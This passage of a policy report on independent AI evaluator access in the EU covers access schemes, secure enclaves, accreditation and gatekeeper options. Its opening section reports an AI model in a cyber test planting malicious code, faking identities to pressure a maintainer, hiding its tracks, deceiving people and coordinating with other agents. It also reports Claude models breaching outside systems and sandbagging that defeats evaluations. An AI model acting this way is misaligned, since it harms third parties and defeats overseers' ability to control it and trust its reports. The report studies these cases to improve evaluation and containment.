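Besides deliberate attacks and human mistakes, Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model itself, but mostly leave it aside. Two months after their report came out, such misbehaviour caused a serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

The institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. The institute turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers so that the agents would have what a capable human attacker has.

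In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to other people. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

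The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine out of 43 runs. The institute also found one such run out of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none out of 44 with the other five models. These are small numbers from one unusual task, so they are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere.

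The institute's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into treating the task as impossible to solve within the rules. But the same behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against real systems, because the institute had not thought that necessary for models with alignment training.

An explicit instruction might have helped, but there is reason to doubt it would have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An evaluator therefore can't rely on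 a model to work out where the test ends, or to stop there if it does.

The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In July, people who knew nothing about the test had to do much of the work of preventing harm. They included the maintainer and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

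The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute could resume most of its evaluations, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, and to practise shutting a test down.

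This incident is weak evidence against giving outsiders access, because developers' own tests have failed in similar ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put it online. But the same outside partner had built all four tests, so outsiders can introduce faults too.

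Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, defended the institute's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

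### What the ordinary safeguards cover

If Meta had kept LLaMA on its own servers and offered an API, the approved researchers would have had no weights to leak. But an API doesn't prevent distillation, and detailed outputs can reveal part of a model's design. A model calculates its scores for the possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and 4,000 internal numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can therefore work out the length of the internal list.

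That number alone is far from enough to rebuild the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) think that contracts could manage this risk when developers give evaluators token probabilities, and that software might one day detect the systematic queries such an attack requires.

On-site testing suits more sensitive material, such as weights or internal incident records. Evaluators work on the developer's computers and can't easily copy files out. They can still remember what they read, so the developer also relies on confidentiality terms. The developer can also see almost everything the evaluators do on site.

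Expiring accounts keep access from outlasting the test and reduce the damage from stolen passwords. If an account expires on the last day of a ten-day test, a thief who finds its password a month later can't use it. Hurel and colleagues also recommend physical security keys and giving each account only the permissions its test requires. None of these measures stops an approved evaluator from misusing a valid account.

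Logs can reveal such misuse, for example a long series of queries that looks like distillation, but only if someone checks the right ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth dated from January but went unnoticed until August, when Anthropic was gathering material for METR and found it in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

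An isolated network can stop an agent from reaching real systems, but it may also keep the agent from tools that a realistic attack would use. Testers can compromise by allowing connections only to approved addresses. They should also check the isolation before they start, since Anthropic's four incidents happened over a connection that was supposed to be closed. In the institute's July test, the agents stayed inside their sandbox, an environment sealed off from the institute's other systems. The sandbox didn't protect people on the internet, because the institute had deliberately left its internet connection open.

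### Protecting the tests as well as the model

Most of these safeguards protect the developer, and some of them expose the evaluator. A developer that logs every query can read the evaluator's private test questions. This is one half of the mutual privacy problem, which Bucknall and colleagues define with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the developer (the model's owner) wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the developer. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if each side's secrets overlap with what the other requires:

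*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need the training data to find out whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer, while the developer keeps that data secret for commercial or legal reasons. The developer may also want to watch the test to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, but that would show it the questions.

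Evaluators want secrecy partly to keep their questions out of training data. They also want it because tests for cyber or biological risks may contain dangerous information, and because even knowing the method can help a developer cheat. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when evaluators are using its model.

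Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but evaluators can't easily check this. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Keeping tests secret from the developer can also make an audit less thorough. After reading an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the developer can provide much of that help as extra access or information, without seeing the tests. Evaluators may then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows, but this seems acceptable when they are checking whether the developer's own claims are true.

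The simplest solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the tests and confirms to each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the same organisation.

Secure enclaves replace some of that trust with hardware. The chip encrypts data while processing it, so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and produces a signed record of the software it is running. Each side can use this record to check that only the agreed software handles its secrets. In March 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described a proof of concept that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Pour Demain's later trial on the open model GLM-5.1 went beyond benchmarks to activations, so model size is no longer an obvious obstacle.

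An evaluator's program running in an enclave could still hide pieces of the model's weights in its results. The developer could inspect the program to rule this out, but would then learn about the test. Limiting the amount of output that leaves the enclave would help. At one byte for each of its 744 billion parameters, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes, so smuggling it out at one megabyte a day would take about 2,000 years. Evaluators would then have to analyse activations inside the enclave, because exporting the raw activations would soon exceed the limit.

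A developer could also use a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that a particular model produced a given score without revealing the model's weights. The developer might also be able to prove that the model it sells is the one the evaluator tested. But Bucknall and colleagues knew of no way to prove that the operator of an API isn't keeping logs, and the auditing schemes they reviewed let the developer see the whole audit. Producing a zero-knowledge proof also takes far more computing than running the model. For now, enclaves look closer to practical use for large models.

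### What access costs the developer

Developers do much of the work these safeguards require. Hurel and colleagues sort their recommended controls into 21 groups, and assign eight to developers alone and the other 13 to developers and evaluators jointly. The developer's staff have to vet people, set up accounts, review logs, answer questions and fix the interface when it fails.

Developers don't appear to publish how many hours this takes, so any estimate is rough. If a company hosts five evaluators before each release, and each needs half of one engineer's time for four weeks, that is ten engineer-weeks per release. With a major release every two months, the work would occupy a little more than one engineer all year. Even if the true figure were five times higher, a leading developer could staff it.

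Engineers' time may be a bigger problem than money. The engineers who can provide activations or fix an unreleased model's API are often the people trying to finish that model. Ten engineer-weeks are also a much larger share of a 30-person start-up's engineering time than of OpenAI's or Google's.

Some kinds of access take more staff time and equipment per evaluator than others. A developer can build a research API once and reuse it, but every on-site visit needs a host, equipment and supervision. Developers could reduce the burden by giving most evaluators a standard package and arranging on-site work only when a test needs it. Limited staff is a good reason to restrict how many evaluators work at once, but a large company should still be able to admit some.

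Outside evaluation can also save a developer trouble. Anthropic found its fourth incident, in which its model broke into someone else's system, because it was preparing transcripts for METR. Without that work, it might still not know about the break-in.

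## Should cyber access schemes be opened to independent evaluators?

A large developer could admit more evaluators without building much. Anthropic and OpenAI could accept safety evaluation as a reason for joining their existing cyber access schemes, and the EU's Blueprint could name independent evaluators among the organisations it covers. Nobody prominent appears to have proposed exactly this, and the arguments for it come mostly from people who wanted something slightly different.

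### Who has come close to proposing it

RUSI comes closest to recommending this. Its commentary treats evaluators and defenders as separate groups, but criticises developers for setting the terms of access for both ad hoc. It says fragmented access leaves "the very people meant to provide assurance least able to give it". RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone excluded from a tier can appeal. It recommends an industry-wide standard, which could cover both groups without putting them in one scheme.

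In September more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier company to let evaluators work inside it, with the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They also want "additional, broader forms of access for independent researchers", which could include places in a cyber scheme, though the letter doesn't mention one. Apollo Research and AVERI instead suggested official guidelines on what access counts as "state of the art" under the AI Act's Code of Practice.

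People writing about European access, however, mostly want Europeans to be able to use the models. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as editorial lead, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe to thrive. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises advice from over 100 experts, who wanted the EU to be able to "access, select, control, and benefit from" frontier models. The summary doesn't mention evaluators. In its response to the Action Plan, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists the criteria for evaluators and the Blueprint as separate actions.

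One reason for caution is that no one has argued for opening cyber access schemes to independent evaluators. Evaluators know what they need, and they have asked for deeper access than a cyber scheme gives.

### Can outsiders check the strongest models?

The main argument for opening the schemes is that developers restrict the models they consider most dangerous, which makes those models the hardest for outsiders to check. This argument applies to fewer models than it might seem. Anthropic built the public Fable 5 on the same technology as Mythos 5, so an evaluator can look for deception in Fable without joining a scheme. Fable's safeguards mainly hinder evaluators who want to measure dangerous abilities. Outsiders know least about the models companies use only internally, and no cyber scheme offers those.

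Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is a good test of how much outsiders can find out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June, when only invited organisations could use it. Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities. Epoch AI distinguished two skills that the debate had mixed up, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use a known flaw in an attack.

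Public evidence was enough to assess the models' ability to develop exploits. Epoch AI combined scores from about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks were also nearly *saturated*, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum, so they could not show the gap, although newer benchmarks could.

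Epoch AI could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was at finding security flaws. No unsaturated benchmark measured this, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations were probably also searching much harder.

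The problem is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If *F* is the number of flaws found, *S* the money spent on searching and *r* the number found per dollar, then

*F* = *r* × *S*

In May, the number of recorded flaws (*F*) was 3.62 times its 2025 level. Outsiders could see *F* but not spending (*S*), so they could not calculate flaws found per dollar (*r*). If spending had also risen to 3.62 times its old level, *r* would not have changed. If spending had only doubled, *r* would have risen by 81%, and if it had risen sixfold, *r* would have fallen by about 40%. The real relationship is more complicated, because easy flaws run out and organisations take time to record what they find.

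Other evidence was mixed. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

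An evaluator with a cyber login could do much better by giving Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then having people check every flaw the models reported. The evaluator would need a model that won't refuse the work, money for queries, and permission to test the code, but not access to activations or fine-tuning. Anthropic's Defense Access now looks close to sufficient, so the schemes could already help with this question if they accepted evaluation as a purpose.

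The part that Epoch AI did settle also depended on organisations with access to Mythos. Its scores for the model came from sources such as Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and XBOW, a security company with access. Epoch AI could not confirm the details of XBOW's test. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI could not include this result because the institute had not published the average progress, which the index required.

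### What evaluators would add

Defenders report on what they use the model for. Epoch AI quotes several Project Glasswing members. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Such reports help other defenders, but they don't cover whether the model deceives its users or could escape their control.

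A defender might still stumble on such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute was running a hacking test in July when Mythos 5 began deceiving real people. But someone who isn't looking for deception may mistake it for an ordinary error, and a company that recognises it has no particular reason to publish the finding. Evaluators would look for it deliberately, so this argument for admitting them is sound, but a cyber scheme wouldn't necessarily give them the tools to find it.

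Reusing the vetting would save some work, since a developer would want the same basic checks on an evaluator's identity and security. RUSI says the reasonable arguments for tiered access include being able to vet experts and give them versions with and without guardrails. But Anthropic's other checks test whether someone attacks computer systems professionally. They would not show whether an evaluator can design a sound test for deception or is independent of Anthropic.

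Public bodies also need help. LaCasse cites a Politico report that officials in the AI Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis. The same article quotes Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, describing Mythos's "significant capabilities" based on the office's own analysis, although the office had no access to the model at the time. It was presumably relying on evidence that others had produced, as Epoch AI did.

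Letting in independent evaluators adds capacity only if there are enough of them. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) and the French AI safety centre CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and found too little public-interest research on how people could misuse AI for cyberattacks. They also ask who pays for this research and who does it. Free access is of little use to a group that can't afford staff. If the AI Office and evaluators compete for the same few specialists, moving specialists between them adds little capacity overall.

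The last argument is that a company should not be the only one to choose its examiners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz considers them credible, but OpenAI chose them and could choose others next time if it disliked their reports.

Opening the cyber schemes would not fix this, because Anthropic and OpenAI also run those. The argument supports letting someone other than the companies decide who gets access, or at least publishing the criteria and allowing appeals, whichever scheme evaluators use. Even then, the evaluators might not be independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members have close ties to the industry and to the same group of charities.

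### The objections

#### More users mean more leaks

Each new account is one more that someone could steal or misuse. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations by June, so adding 20 evaluators would have increased membership by 10%, and the expected number of incidents by the same proportion if evaluators were as likely as other members to cause one. The percentage increase would be smaller now that Anthropic accepts individuals and sets no default limit on users with Defense Access.

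Evaluators may be riskier than the average member, though. They try to bring out dangerous behaviour, often with fewer safeguards, and the July incident showed how badly such a test can go. The best reply is that access through a login doesn't give evaluators the model's weights, and that developers can require isolation and live monitoring for risky tests. That reply holds if evaluators ask only for the access defenders get, but it is weaker if they also ask for helpful-only versions.

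Some people go further and argue that restricting these models is pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking tools to benign users. If they are right, one more leak would matter less. But in the same month Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had a clear lead in developing exploits, and RUSI thought closed models still had the advantage in the hardest part of that work. A lead of a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws. This argument therefore rests on a premise that the evidence from June doesn't support, and it doesn't apply to biological risk.

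#### A cyber login may be the wrong tool

This objection is mostly right. The minimum access Apollo Research sets for testing deception includes raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and activations. A scheme built for security teams offers none of these as standard. The Future of Life Institute (2026) points to METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR called "not robust to sandbagging by the model". An evaluator with an ordinary cyber login would have much the same problem.

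Access through these schemes would also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't see by logging in to a released model.

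The reply holds for a narrower group, such as people who measure hacking ability or count how often an agent cheats on security tasks. They can learn a lot from running the model and recording what it does.

#### Governments already test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute's results helped Epoch AI see how much stronger the April version was. An independent evaluator might add little by repeating these tests.

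But government testing cannot always be relied on. Anthropic did not include the institute in testing before it released Mythos 5.1, and ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence. Different testers may also disagree, which is useful to know. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. This argument for admitting independent evaluators holds if they test something different or check a surprising result, and if they are free to publish.

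#### Developers may delay releases or leave Europe out

Cyber access schemes cover models that developers have already released, at least to selected users, so letting evaluators join can't delay a launch. Pre-release testing can delay a launch, but it is a separate proposal.

It is harder to say whether a developer would respond to European demands by withholding its models from Europe. The Blueprint is voluntary, so a company that disliked a clause about evaluators could ignore it and keep its European customers. This makes withdrawal over the Blueprint unlikely, but it also means the clause might achieve nothing.

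A binding rule would carry more risk. The AI Office's experts thought the EU had substantial leverage, including its market size and regulatory strength, but nobody has tested whether it is enough to make a reluctant company give evaluators access. That leverage looks less certain because, as The Next Web reports, the Commission has already agreed to scale back parts of the AI Act to improve competitiveness, and the US increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

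#### Washington may forbid it

The US government has already cut off foreign users once, in June. That order would also have applied to an American evaluator with European staff. RUSI thinks a shared standard would give companies more political weight to resist such pressure. A standard might help them argue against an order before it is issued, but it would not allow them to refuse a binding one.

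Neither side has a good answer to this, but it is no reason to treat evaluators worse than defenders, because the same order would also cut off a defender such as a Spanish bank. Evaluators could prepare for losing access by running the most important tests first and practising on open models.

### Three ways to give evaluators access

The Commission could widen the Blueprint, build a separate route for evaluators, or rely on the powers it already has under the AI Act.

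| | Widen the Blueprint | Separate evaluator route | AI Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission would do | Name evaluators as research actors and accept the study of models as a purpose | Set qualifications and recommend terms for access and publication | Use Articles 91 and 92 when it has grounds |
| Likely timing | End of 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | Already in force |
| Most useful for | Measuring hacking ability | Deception, loss of control, biology and models used internally | Checking a developer that may be breaking the rules |
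| Who could take part | European organisations | Qualified evaluators, possibly from anywhere | Experts the Commission appoints |
| If a developer refuses | No penalty | AI Office could ask how else it meets Article 55 | Fine |
| Main weakness | Wrong kind of access for most safety tests | Slow, and still depends largely on developers | No regular access for independent work |

Widening the Blueprint would take little time or effort, because the European Commission already lists "research actors" as an example and would only have to make clear that this includes people who study the model itself. It should also recommend that developers let these researchers publish comparisons between models. However, developers and officials might then treat the question of evaluator access as settled, even though a group testing for deception would have gained almost nothing.

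The AI Office is already moving towards a separate route for evaluators. After a workshop that produced the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, it announced another workshop for January 2027, on evaluators who work inside companies. The Commission wants views on whether these evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data and incident records, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long they should stay at a company, when the company may remove or delay their findings, and how to settle disputes about the scope of their work.

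These are the right questions, and evaluators could answer few of them through a cyber scheme. But ideas from a workshop are still far from a working system. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators inside a company may come across secrets unrelated to their work, and that hosting evaluators takes time from other projects. They suggest supervision, separate work areas and standard contracts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's first agreements already fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

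Relying on the AI Act alone would avoid another layer of guidance, and it is the only option that works when a company refuses to cooperate. However, the Commission, with its small staff, would have to start each evaluation itself, and it need not publish the results. As Martino Lena points out, developers would also still decide much of what counts as safe. Independent work is one way to challenge their criteria, but the Act provides no regular access for it.

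The separate route deserves most of the effort because it is the only one designed around what safety evaluators need. The AI Act's powers would give developers a reason to cooperate with it. The Commission should still widen the Blueprint to include people who measure models' hacking ability. They need little beyond what defenders already get, and could otherwise wait a year or more for access. They could then run the comparison Epoch AI was missing, using the same code and budget for each model.

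## Who would count as qualified, and who should decide?

Whichever route the Commission chooses, someone has to decide which evaluators may use it. Developers currently decide, mostly by invitation. The alternative is to publish criteria and apply them to everyone. The main candidate criteria are technical skill, independence, information security and a record of responsible disclosure.

### How to check an evaluator

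Published work shows how a team designs tests and deals with odd results. But evaluators do some of their most relevant work under confidentiality agreements, and the European Commission is asking experts how to count that work toward an evaluator's qualifications. Developers could give confidential references, though a developer could punish a critic with a bad one.

A practical exam would depend less on reputation. An examiner could give applicants several open models and ask which ones were deliberately underperforming, as Taylor and colleagues did in their blind test. The exam would need enough models to make passing by luck unlikely. Someone who guessed would have a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten. Setting the pass mark is harder, because the blue team in Taylor's experiment was competent and still got only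 two out of five. Examiners should therefore also mark how applicants worked and whether they admitted what they could not determine.

Independence covers both money and governance. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says that developers should not own or govern the evaluators they host, or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. A gatekeeper can confirm much of this from accounts, contracts and lists of board members. Private shareholdings and job negotiations are harder to see, so for those it would have to rely on signed declarations and penalties for false ones.

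The level of information security an evaluator needs depends on what it will hold. A team that logs in to the developer's computers has to protect its accounts and notes, while a team that keeps its own copy of a helpful-only model needs security closer to the developer's. An outside security firm can test either team's security. Small teams often find it easier to borrow the developer's laptops than to build a secure facility.

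A gatekeeper can assess whether an applicant discloses findings responsibly by looking at how it handled earlier ones. Software maintainers who received the applicant's bug reports can say whether it warned them in time and kept dangerous details private. New groups have no such record, but they could use a lower-risk model or work with an experienced partner at first.

### What the AI Office has proposed

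In its Action Plan of 7 July 2026, the European Commission promised criteria for the outside evaluators that developers use under the Code of Practice. Eight days later, the AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop. Nineteen of the 20 organisations it had selected took part.

The proposed system would score evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". According to the European Commission's account, published on 21 October, participants liked the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the result as its current view, which may change.

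As of early December, the final criteria do not appear to have been published. In its call for the January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside companies, the European Commission still asks who could grade evaluators and whether there should be public tiers. It also raises the rotation of individual evaluators and cooling-off periods, in which people who leave a developer must wait before evaluating it.

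A scoring system needs a minimum for each quality as well as a total. Otherwise, a team that scores ten out of ten for skill and two for independence would get the same total as a team that scores six for both, even though only the second should be testing a powerful model.

According to the European Commission's invitation, the workshop did not cover the AI Act's scientific panel or the experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92. The Blueprint will have its own criteria. A non-profit might therefore have to prove its competence three times, unless the Commission accepts the same evidence each time.

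Applicants for the workshop needed experience with high-quality evaluations or a record of leading ideas in the field. This made the discussion informed, but it also meant that established evaluators helped shape the standards their future competitors will face. The pool of evaluators is larger than this group, since more than 70 organisations attended a European Commission evaluation workshop in December 2024.

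### Stricter rules for stronger conclusions

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Higher levels have stricter independence rules. AALs differ from AL1 to AL3 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, which describe how much access an evaluator has.

| Level | Typical work | Who does it | Independence | Rough cost |
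|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system | One organisation or a small team | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months on systems and company practices | Accredited organisations | Cooling-off periods; varied income; public terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access | Several accredited auditors | Money comes from someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
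| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks able to catch a company that lies | Several separate teams, probably with government | Teams share no dependencies | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and in January 2026 the top two levels were not yet feasible.

The scheme makes sense for small groups, which could do AAL-1 work without accreditation. However, an AAL-1 audit cannot rule out abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. Auditors start using a model's internals to look for sandbagging at AAL-2, which requires accreditation and perhaps a million dollars. A small group that specialises in studying deception by models would therefore find AAL-1 the easiest level to enter, even though it suits the group's work least.

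### When the developer chooses and pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that banning payment by results is not enough to make evaluators independent, because they may still think future contracts or access depend on a favourable report. It calls for progress towards other ways of paying them by the end of 2026.

Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. This limit would be hard to apply in AI because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from four of them would get 25% from each. To get less than 10% from each, it would have to earn more than 60% of its income elsewhere.

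Staff can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, because its checklist covers only current jobs with the developer or its direct competitors. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could answer "no" to the employment question. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. The checklist is still too narrow, because a job offer can influence an evaluator more than a past job.

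Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even that it still holds the stake. But an investor that competes with the developer could gain from a harsh report, just as the developer could gain from a favorable one. American heart associations address such conflicts with a rule that experts with ties to a competing product may discuss a guideline but may not vote on the recommendations that product affects.

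The main defence of the present arrangement is that developers know which skills a test needs, and that evaluators would lose their reputation if they sold favourable results. Reputation provides some protection, but only if outsiders can tell a weak audit from a sound one, which is difficult when the terms are secret. Banning everyone who has worked for an AI company or holds shares in one would exclude many of the people who can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they audit, while its recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

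A common fund, such as the one Tech Policy Press describes, would address payment but not access. An agreement could protect access by guaranteeing the evaluator several visits over a fixed period, so that one critical report would not end the relationship.

### When the rules shut people out

Strict accreditation could leave the work to a few large firms. A university team may have excellent researchers but no compliance department, and a new group can't build a track record if it needs one to get access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

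*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tiered accreditation. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still take on limited roles, and academics could get extra training. Soder and Oueslati want the EU and its member states to support new assessors with grants, competitions and other funding.

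These measures would bring more people into audits, but someone with a limited role under a large firm doesn't choose what the audit investigates, so small groups also need a way to run their own projects. The gatekeeper could base requirements on how dangerous the access is rather than on the size of the organisation. A team that only queries a model with its safeguards on would need little more than an identity check, while a team that fine-tunes a helpful-only version would need thorough vetting, even if it came from a famous university.

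### Possible gatekeepers

| Gatekeeper | Main advantage | Main problem | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its security risks | Can turn away critics | Decides almost all applications |
| AI Office | Public authority that already works with evaluators | Few staff; companies fear sharing secrets with their regulator | Developing criteria; chooses its own experts under Article 92 |
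| ENISA | Understands cybersecurity | Deception and biology lie outside its field | Will control access to the planned testing platform |
| National authority | Close to local universities and small groups | Standards could differ between 27 countries | The Commission, not national authorities, supervises general-purpose models |
| Independent accreditor | Could specialise in inspecting evaluators | Industry or established evaluators could capture it | Does not exist |

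*Frontier AI Auditing* favours an independent accreditor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI version could ask a second auditor, with equal access, to repeat an audit, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Some of the paper's contributors come from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that such a body would oversee. They therefore have an interest in its design, though they are also proposing to submit to inspection.

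Building this body could take years. Until then, the AI Office is the best choice to decide whether an organisation is competent and independent. The developer should keep a say in whether a particular project is safe, since it knows the model. If it refuses a project, it should have to give reasons that someone else can review. ENISA could advise on security.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

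EU law already divides the decision in roughly this way for social media data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers who want internal data from a very large platform or search engine apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

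If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides.

The Act has applied in full since February 2024, but researchers could not use the vetted route until 29 October 2025, after the Commission had written the detailed rules. The Irish regulator has to decide a large share of the applications because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

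A simpler part of Article 40 lets researchers get public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platforms. Because no regulator approves each request, the platforms had more room to obstruct. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its treatment of researchers. A legal right isn't enough to secure access, but it did give the Commission something to enforce.

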